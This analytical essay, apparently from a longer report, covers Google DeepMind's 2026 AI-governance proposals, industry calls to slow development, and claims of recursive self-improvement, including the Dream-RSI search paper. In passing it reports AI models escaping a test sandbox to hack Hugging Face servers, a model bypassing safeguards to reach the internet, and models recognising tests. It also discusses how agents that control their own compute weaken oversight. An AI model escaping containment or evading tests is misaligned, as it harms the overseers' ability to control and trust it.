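In the same interview he described the coming year of AI agents as "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. He thought Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had usefully shown how unprepared businesses and governments were. He also welcomed the US government's first steps back towards regulating safety, including a possible order to test models before release.

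Later that week he told an audience at Stanford that AI left humanity "little margin for error" over the next decade. He said the public was "right to be concerned" and called for more international coordination on regulation within five to ten years, The Stanford Daily reported. He then expected AGI in about four years, so coordination in five to ten could have come too late. By July he was talking about a timescale of months.

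### The July proposal

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for the most advanced AI. He had spent months discussing the plan with the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

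A month earlier, the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, and neither side had an established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Hassabis wants the AI industry to provide most of the money for the new body, because it would need well-paid experts and a lot of computing power. He told Axios that most of its board members should be independent, with the rest representing industry, government and open-source developers.

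The system would work in stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", whichever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public. All other models, such as those from start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. The body encourages developers of frontier models to publish technical details, protect their computers, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research.
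3. Developers voluntarily submit each frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests it with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, looking for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology and for signs that the model deceives people or gets round its safeguards.
4. The body updates its tests, perhaps every three months at first, and drops those that have become too easy. It initially consults the developers about the tests, but later writes its own and keeps them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
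5. Once the tests prove reliable, the government makes passing them a condition for deploying a frontier model in the United States.

If the danger grew, the body Hassabis proposed could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Amodei had suggested an agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's proposed body would gain a similar power only at the last stage, and he set no date for it.

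Updating the tests every three months is reasonable. Between May and September 2026, the best AI systems went from solving under half of FrontierMath's hardest level to saturating it. An annual update would have left the body using a test that the best models had already mastered.

The threshold for frontier models is easier to manipulate. Hassabis expects companies to want the label because it carries prestige, which may be true while the review is voluntary. But once a model must pass the tests before release, a company could save time by keeping its benchmark scores just under the threshold. Models that recognise tests, as Gemini 4 Argon often does, are a further problem.

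The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* notes that the exemption for smaller models counters the charge of regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to hold back small ones. The large companies could still gain influence, since they would pay for the body and help design its first tests. Their influence would depend largely on whether the independent board members used their majority and how soon the body could write its own tests.

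Open models are harder to regulate. Hassabis told Axios that, within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities and pose far worse biological and nuclear threats. His proposal covers these models, but a rule about the American market has little effect on a file that anyone can download from another country. He hopes other countries will adopt shared standards based on the American ones, but that would probably take much longer than 18 months.

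### The call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first of these.

Hassabis, by then the laboratory's chair, backed him within a day. "The details need working through, but the direction is correct," he wrote in a post quoted in full in The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. He added that this was why Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, but Hassabis did not do so for Google DeepMind, as Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) noted.

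Anthropic would hire Amodei's evaluators and give them a desk, a badge, a company laptop and about as much access as its own risk teams, but they could publish their findings without its approval. Infobae contrasts this with Hassabis's plan to put the supervisor outside the company, under government oversight. The two plans could work together. An outside body is more independent but would see a model only shortly before release, while evaluators inside the company could see whether staff were already using the model to build its successor.

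Others wanted governments to take the decision away from the companies. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, who advises Anthropic, welcomed Amodei's essay but said the pace of research was "too important to be left to the labs". He wrote that voluntary testing before release had been right for 2023 but was no longer enough, an objection that applies directly to the first stage of Hassabis's plan. He also wanted governments to have an honest picture of how close the laboratories were to recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and called for an international treaty to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

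In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Competition law may prevent a coordinated slowdown, because companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. It was unclear whether American regulators would allow one.

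### Three dangers with different remedies

In October Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that recent hacks by AI agents were "early warning shots". He said the damage had been limited because the systems weren't yet very powerful, but that major incidents were possible in the next year or two (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*, 2026). In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

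These incidents are examples of AI getting out of control, a danger Hassabis often discusses together with misuse and the race between developers. In his July essay he discusses hacking and biological weapons, then self-improving systems, then the race. He offers the standards body as a remedy for all of them, though it would help with some much more than others.

Misuse mostly happens after a model is released, because criminals need access to it, so it makes sense to test models before release. In Dublin, Hassabis also suggested giving new models to cybersecurity defenders before anyone else, so that they could fix weaknesses first. He wanted to "asymmetrically power the defenders", according to Cybernews. Early access works best if attackers don't have a similar model from another company.

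People can lose control of a model long before its release. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a review 30 days before release could have come too late. Hassabis gave advice more relevant to this danger in Dublin, where he urged companies to build secure places to test agents and to learn about containment from experts in nuclear power and biology.

Self-improvement makes the timing of tests more important. If a model is good at AI research, its developer has a strong reason to use it for that as soon as possible, and may have started work on a successor before outsiders have tested anything. Hassabis writes that people will need strong safeguards to keep control of "recursively self-improving systems", but none of the tests he lists would measure how much a model speeds up AI research. The standards body could add one, since Google DeepMind's framework already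 has critical capability levels for it. But the body would have to test models when the company's staff start to use them, instead of waiting until the company is ready to sell them.

Tests of individual models cannot detect the danger of a race, because every laboratory could pass every test while the field still moved too fast for people to understand what they were building. Only the proposal's clause about a coordinated slowdown addresses this danger, and it is the least developed part. Hassabis does not say what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide, how long it would last or how the body would include Chinese laboratories.

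### What Google held back

Google DeepMind competed in the AI race throughout this period. At Davos, shortly before he suggested a slower pace, Hassabis said the laboratory had returned to the top of the rankings by recovering its "startup mentality", and that it was releasing models in Google's products faster and faster. In the month his essay on the standards body appeared, Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195bn and $205bn, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. In 2023, Futurism had called it a contradiction to warn about a rogue AGI while trying to build AGI.

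Companies in this position can argue that a frontier laboratory has influence it would lose by dropping out of the race. It can test safeguards on the most capable models, and governments listen to it. Hassabis's access to the Trump administration and to other laboratory heads supports the claim about influence. Critics can reply that every competitor can use the same argument, so nobody ever stops, and that influence matters little if it produces only voluntary promises.

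A company that slows down alone can delay a dangerous AI system by no more than its lead over its closest rival. Suppose Google would build such a system in 24 months and its closest rival in 30. If Google takes six months longer, the world gets six more months to prepare, but if it takes a year longer, the world still gets only six because the rival gets there first. This assumes the rival keeps to its own pace, though it might slow down with Google or speed up to take the lead. The leading laboratories are close in progress, so Hassabis has good reason to insist on coordination. For the same reason, an unnecessary short delay would do little harm to safety, though Google could lose customers.

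On 30 September, Google announced that the public would have to wait for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kavukcuoglu wrote that abilities at this level needed a gradual release. Google offered the US government access first and planned to collect feedback from testers, according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a report by the Slovenian news site 24ur. The day before the announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had signed voluntary safety commitments with Trump and other company heads.

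The 13-day wait gave defenders a head start against misuse but did not slow self-improvement, because Google's engineers were already using Argon to write code and design algorithms. In November Google released two more models, Hydrogen and Neon, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* noted.

Google DeepMind's two main American competitors delayed training as well as release. OpenAI did so in September, after one of its models bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes both delays and mentions none at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged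 that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage.

Amodei also announced an experiment aimed at the self-improvement loop. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. If a new model takes a year to develop, the wait adds only about 4%. The wait matters more if development gets faster, because it would limit Anthropic to at most 26 generations a year even if each took half as long to develop as the last. Google's Frontier Safety Framework instead relies on internal approval, and only for models that have reached a tracked or critical level.

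## 2026: Google DeepMind credits self-improvement for its progress

In 2025 Google DeepMind's best evidence of self-improvement was AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time. The laboratory's executives made much larger claims in 2026. In May they predicted that AI agents would soon help improve Gemini, and by the end of November the laboratory's new head credited self-improvement with the laboratory's recent progress. None of them said how large the effect was, and some of their remarks point to other causes.

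### From prediction to claim

When Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, Logan Kilpatrick interviewed Dean, Shazeer, Kavukcuoglu and Oriol Vinyals, the third co-lead of Gemini, and asked what they expected to be announcing a year later. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, which sometimes mixes up the speakers, attributes the main answer to Kavukcuoglu, who named "self-learning". He said the laboratory already used its models to write research code and would eventually "start relying on these models to improve various components of Gemini itself", at least in experiments. He expected to be talking about results by 2027.

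Dean went a little further, predicting "significant components of our models being generated by the models themselves", though "under the guidance of our researchers". Kilpatrick predicted that a manager who now asks a colleague to try an idea and report back next week would ask the model instead.

They also described the obstacles. Vinyals called evaluation "incredibly hard", because a good test must predict what users will value and must not leak into the training data. Another of the four said a language model needs about a thousand times as much data as a very capable person to reach similar abilities. Agents also have to use tools that engineers built to work at human speed. In one extreme example from the conversation, an agent spends 29 and a half days of a 30-day task waiting, so a model that thought infinitely fast would save only half a day.

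By the end of August two of the four had new jobs. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory from Hassabis, who became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Dean left to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning experiments, with Google as an investor. He and his colleagues had expected running experiments to be the next stage of AI research that agents would take on.

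The same month, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said at a summit at the University of California, Berkeley, that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis", according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. He admitted that AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far", and warned of an "air pocket" if the revenue never came. But he thought it unwise to bet against RSI because "the makings of RSI" were already there.

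Alphabet's accounts showed the gap he described. In one quarter the company spent $44.9bn on capital projects, about twice as much as a year earlier, and reported its first negative free cash flow, about -$5.9bn. An executive who has to justify that much spending has a strong reason to believe in self-improvement, so his statement is better evidence of Google's strategy than of what its models can do.

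Sekhon compared the process to steam engines, which helped to build the next steam engines. The comparison is fair, but it supports only a weak version of the claim, because engineers designed each engine and progress took generations. Steam engines meet the loosest definition of RSI, but so does almost every technology.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more careful. "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," he said in an interview summarised in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, meaning a full loop without people. He also said that Google had "RSI loops along with AI researchers in various aspects of model development". Like Sekhon, he used the term for partial loops that already existed, but he distinguished them from the full loop.

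Kilpatrick described the partial version in more detail on The Pomp Podcast, released on 16 September. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, he said Google DeepMind could already see a feedback loop in which AI systems became more useful for building other AI systems, and suggested that the other leading laboratories saw it too. He pointed to the release of recent Gemini versions a few weeks apart as a sign of this. He hoped Gemini 4 would show the benefits and help Google catch up with some of its competitors.

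### What Kavukcuoglu said in November

Kavukcuoglu made two sets of statements in November, about ten days apart. The first was on Google DeepMind's podcast, in the episode *Gemini and the path to AGI with Koray Kavukcuoglu*, released on 19 November. Recursive self-improvement is "the topic on everyone's mind", according to the episode's description on Moon FM (2026).

He told the presenter, Hannah Fry, that AI agents now control part of the laboratory's computing power and use it to run experiments for future Gemini models. In some parts of the research process, models test hypotheses on their own, build and train small test models, and evaluate the results, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). He expects the agents' share of the computing power to grow. He also said that the laboratory had not reached full recursive self-improvement, according to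 Schock's *Deepmind* (2026), which cites The Decoder's summary of the episode.

This is a big change from the coding assistants that Hassabis called "soft self-improvement" in May. In some areas, agents now seem to do at least three of the six stages of building a model: writing code, running experiments and judging the results. It is less clear who chooses the questions. Schock writes that the agents plan their experiments, and Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that they decide which ones to run. An agent could do both while working on a goal that a researcher set. People would still decide what goes into the full-size model and when Google releases it.

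Agents that can decide how to use computing power are harder to oversee. An engineer who reviews an AI system's code sees each change before it takes effect, but an agent with its own computing budget can run many experiments, drop most of them and present a conclusion. A researcher who reads only the conclusion can't easily tell what the agent tried, which makes the agent's written reasoning more valuable as a record. Kavukcuoglu said that Google DeepMind doesn't reward this reasoning during training, so that people can check an agent's intentions in ordinary language before it acts.

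He also described a form of self-improvement within training, in which Gemini generates some of its own data and explores possible solutions to find strategies that people have never written down, much as AlphaZero did in chess. But he said the laboratory would keep using human data because it keeps the models useful and helps them understand how people like to work. On this point he is closer to Hughes and colleagues, who want AI to learn from people what is worth exploring, than to Silver and Sutton, who expect most future learning to come from a system's own experience.

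Kavukcuoglu thinks there will never be a benchmark for AGI, because no test captures the core of intelligence. In his view, AGI begins when people trust everyday products to make decisions, as they would trust a colleague. If he is right, the agents face a severe form of the Evaluation Problem, because winning users' trust takes months. He also acknowledged that models can produce realistic video of flowing water or colliding objects without understanding the physics exactly.

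In an interview with the *Financial Times* on 29 or 30 November, Kavukcuoglu said that AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors and that this was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities, according to Business Standard. Mint (2026) reports that he also credited advances in recursive self-improvement with speeding up development. He insisted that Google would keep human oversight because of the danger of losing control as systems become more capable.

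The leap consisted of four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which had helped Google compete again with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of industry benchmarks. Neon, released on 18 November, balances performance with cost. Kavukcuoglu said that Google's coding platform and the Gemini app had since set records for daily use, but he gave no figures.

Several news organisations presented the interview as an announcement that Gemini was improving itself. Their reports paraphrase the claim about self-improvement and quote Kavukcuoglu directly only on other subjects, as in "Being at the frontier is priority zero and Google is executing." The paraphrases differ in strength. Business Standard describes self-improvement as "driving" Gemini's progress, while unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) reports that he attributed the progress to it only in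 part. Unwire.hk adds that the interview did not quantify the effect or fully explain how Google trains its models.

Kavukcuoglu's statements on the podcast and in the interview are consistent if he used "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. On the podcast, he said that Google hadn't reached *full* recursive self-improvement, a loop that runs without people. In the interview, he credited *advances in* recursive self-improvement, which could include any agent that speeds up a researcher's work. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have thought he was claiming the full loop.

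### Dream-RSI

Google's researchers have published one detailed example of AI improving part of its own research process. Systems such as AlphaEvolve and ERA can make thousands of attempts at a problem, following a strategy that determines which earlier attempt to build on next, how many to run at once and when to stop. People usually write this strategy and don't change it afterward. A better strategy could save a lot of computing, but the obvious way to test one is to run a whole new search.

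Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-RSI*, reuse old searches to test new strategies. They work at Google, Google DeepMind and two American universities. Their method repeats four steps:

1. A language-model agent looks for solutions under the current strategy. The system saves every attempt and its score in a tree, where each attempt branches off the one it built on.
2. The saved trees become a simulator. When a new strategy chooses to continue a branch, the simulator looks up what the agent found there the first time, so nothing has to run again.
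3. An agent studies how the strategy performed and rewrites its code several times. The system tests every version on all the saved trees, a stage the researchers call "dreaming".
4. The best version directs the next real search, which adds another tree to the simulator.

Suppose a first search made 12 attempts, in four branches of three, and found its best solution on the last attempt in the fourth branch. A strategy that finishes each branch before opening the next needs all 12 attempts to find that solution. Another strategy might make the first attempt in every branch and then continue the branch with the highest score, which would take six attempts if the fourth branch scored highest. The simulator can compare the two strategies without making any new attempts.

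Each strategy runs at five settings, from sparing to generous with computing. Its score on a saved tree is

V = Σ (aⱼ − aⱼ₋₁)(B − nⱼ)/B − λ·p

B is the number of attempts in the tree. At setting j, the strategy used nⱼ attempts and reached a fraction aⱼ of the tree's best result. The sum covers only the settings that no other setting beats, in order of attempts used, and a₀ is 0. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises strategies that make attempts one at a time when they could run several at once.

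For example, on a tree with 100 attempts, a strategy might reach 80% of the best result in 20 attempts at one setting and 100% in 50 attempts at another. The sum is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. A strategy that always needs all 100 attempts gets 0.

The simulator has data only on what the agent has already tried. If the first search dropped a branch after one attempt, the simulator can't show whether a second attempt would have led to a breakthrough. The system always keeps the current strategy among the candidates, so the strategy it picks can't score worse than the current one on the saved trees, but it could still do worse in the next real search.

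Zheng, Wu and colleagues tried the method on nine tasks. On eight of them they compared it with a search that had the same agent, the same starting strategy and the same budget per round, but never changed its strategy:

| Task | Fixed strategy | Dream-RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPU kernels (VGG16, LayerNorm) | Reached a given speed | Reached about the same speed in 59% and 44% fewer attempts |
| Two GPU kernels (ConvDiv, ConvMax) | Baseline speed | 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast, for a similar number of attempts |
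| Sum-difference problem (higher is better) | 1.144047 | 1.145427 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |
| Autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.456001 | 1.456375 |
| Lasso solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,587 ms, 550 attempts | 2,931 ms, 317 attempts |
| Lasso solver, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2,517 ms, 3,200 attempts | 2,351 ms, 1,879 attempts |

The clearest gains were on the GPU kernels. The mathematical tasks produced one small improvement, one tie and one slightly worse result, which also fell short of AlphaEvolve's 1.4557 on the same inequality.

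The task was to write a program that quickly computes the lasso, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful variables in a prediction. The agent developed its programs on 17 artificial datasets, and the researchers timed them on six others. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Dream-RSI's program was faster on average than the fixed strategy's program, but only because it was much faster on RCV1, a text dataset that takes far longer than all the others combined. On the other five, it was 13% to 53% slower. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was faster on five of the six.

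In the ninth task, Dream-RSI rewrote a harness, the program around a language model that stores information and decides what the model sees. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. With two runs per task, the number of successful runs rose from 129 of 178 (72.5%) to 144 (80.9%). The best competing harness scored 79%, which is three or four fewer successful runs than Dream-RSI's. The search chose its harness by its score on the same 89 tasks, so the result may be too high. The researchers did not compare Dream-RSI with a fixed strategy because they estimated that doing so would have cost more than $100,000.

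Other tests give some idea of why the method works. On the ConvDiv kernel, Dream-RSI reached a performance of 1.90 when it could replay all its earlier searches and 1.59 when it could replay only the latest, although it also made almost twice as many attempts with the full history. Giving the agent written advice drawn from earlier searches made the final kernels worse, perhaps because the advice narrowed what the agent tried. The evolved strategy cut the number of attempts per round from 110 to 50 while results were improving, then raised it again when they stalled.

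Only the strategy changes in this loop, not the models, the evaluator or the agent that rewrites it. A better strategy therefore doesn't make the agent better at writing strategies. Promptbreeder had the same limit. A faster GPU kernel could make AI cheaper to run, but Zheng, Wu and colleagues don't report using any of their results to train Gemini. Their paper shows that agents can learn to waste less computing during a search, which would be useful to a laboratory that lets agents spend part of its budget.

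### How much did self-improvement contribute?

Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. The figure shows that engineers across the company use AI heavily, but it doesn't measure how much faster they work, and most of Google's code has nothing to do with training Gemini. Anthropic publishes a similar share for its own code. It also publishes how successive Claude models do on its speed test, which at least shows how one research skill changes from model to model. Google has no public equivalent.

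However, the company's most direct assessment, the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Argon was the first of the four models that made up the leap. Unless most of the benefit came after Argon, agents can have sped up only some stages of the work. Either way, self-improvement would explain only part of the leap, as unwire.hk's version of the interview suggests.

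Faster releases are also weak evidence. At the start of September, Kavukcuoglu explained them differently in an interview with Kilpatrick, which Google published two weeks before Kilpatrick cited them as a sign of the feedback loop. Kavukcuoglu said that the laboratory had learned a great deal about training a model to code as an agent, and that after this "the steps have started becoming faster", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*. He also credited projects that ran in parallel, and said that many of the ideas in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 "go back like a year or more".

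Parallel work can shorten the time between releases without making any model quicker to develop. If each model takes nine months and three teams start three months apart, a new model comes out every three months. Schock reports that Google DeepMind works this way, with teams already building the successors of the current generation. To show that agents had sped up development, Google would have to show that each model took less time to develop.

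Another explanation for the progress is that Google used more computing power. Kilpatrick called Gemini 4 the largest and most ambitious pre-training run the company had done. Pichai said that Google was giving up some cloud revenue to keep enough chips for its most advanced models, and that the computing available in 2026 reflected decisions he had made in 2024. A laboratory with more chips can train on more data and run more experiments, whether people or AI systems design them.

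Gemini was also improving steadily before agents had any computing power of their own. In the May conversation, one of the four said that since the first generation, each new Flash model had tended to outperform the previous generation's larger Pro model. Another said that current models could do far more than those of three or four years earlier without being much bigger. People found most of those improvements, and some of the ideas they had already started on would have led to gains in late 2026 anyway.

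Agents could still have contributed a lot. Code that once took a week to write can take an afternoon, and a model that tests ideas overnight gives researchers more results to work with. Kavukcuoglu sees internal results that the public doesn't, but he runs the laboratory that made the progress, and in November the company was trying to show that it had caught up with its competitors.

Giving agents computing power helps only if they use it well, because Google doesn't have enough to go round. Pichai said that everyone in the industry was short and wished they had planned for twice as much. Every chip that an agent uses is therefore one that a researcher can't. Suppose the laboratory has enough computing for 100 experiments a week, that people's experiments lead to ten improvements, and that it then gives agents a fifth of the computing:

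| An agent's experiments succeed | Improvements from people | Improvements from agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as often as people's | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| As often | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Twice as often | 8 | 4 | 12 |

In the first case, the agents slow the laboratory down unless researchers use the time they save to design better experiments. In the third, progress is 20% faster, and giving the agents a larger share would speed it up further. Google has not said which case applies. Kavukcuoglu's plan to increase the agents' share suggests that the laboratory is pleased with the results so far, though the reason may instead be that Google expects the agents to improve.

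Even the third case doesn't show that the loop is recursive. For that, the agents' success rate would have to rise partly because of what earlier agents had found. Outsiders could start to estimate the strength of the feedback if Google published three numbers for each generation: the share of computing that agents control, how often their experiments succeed compared with people's, and how many of the changes in the finished model came from them. Publishing the first two would reveal little about how Gemini works, so commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold them than to withhold training details.
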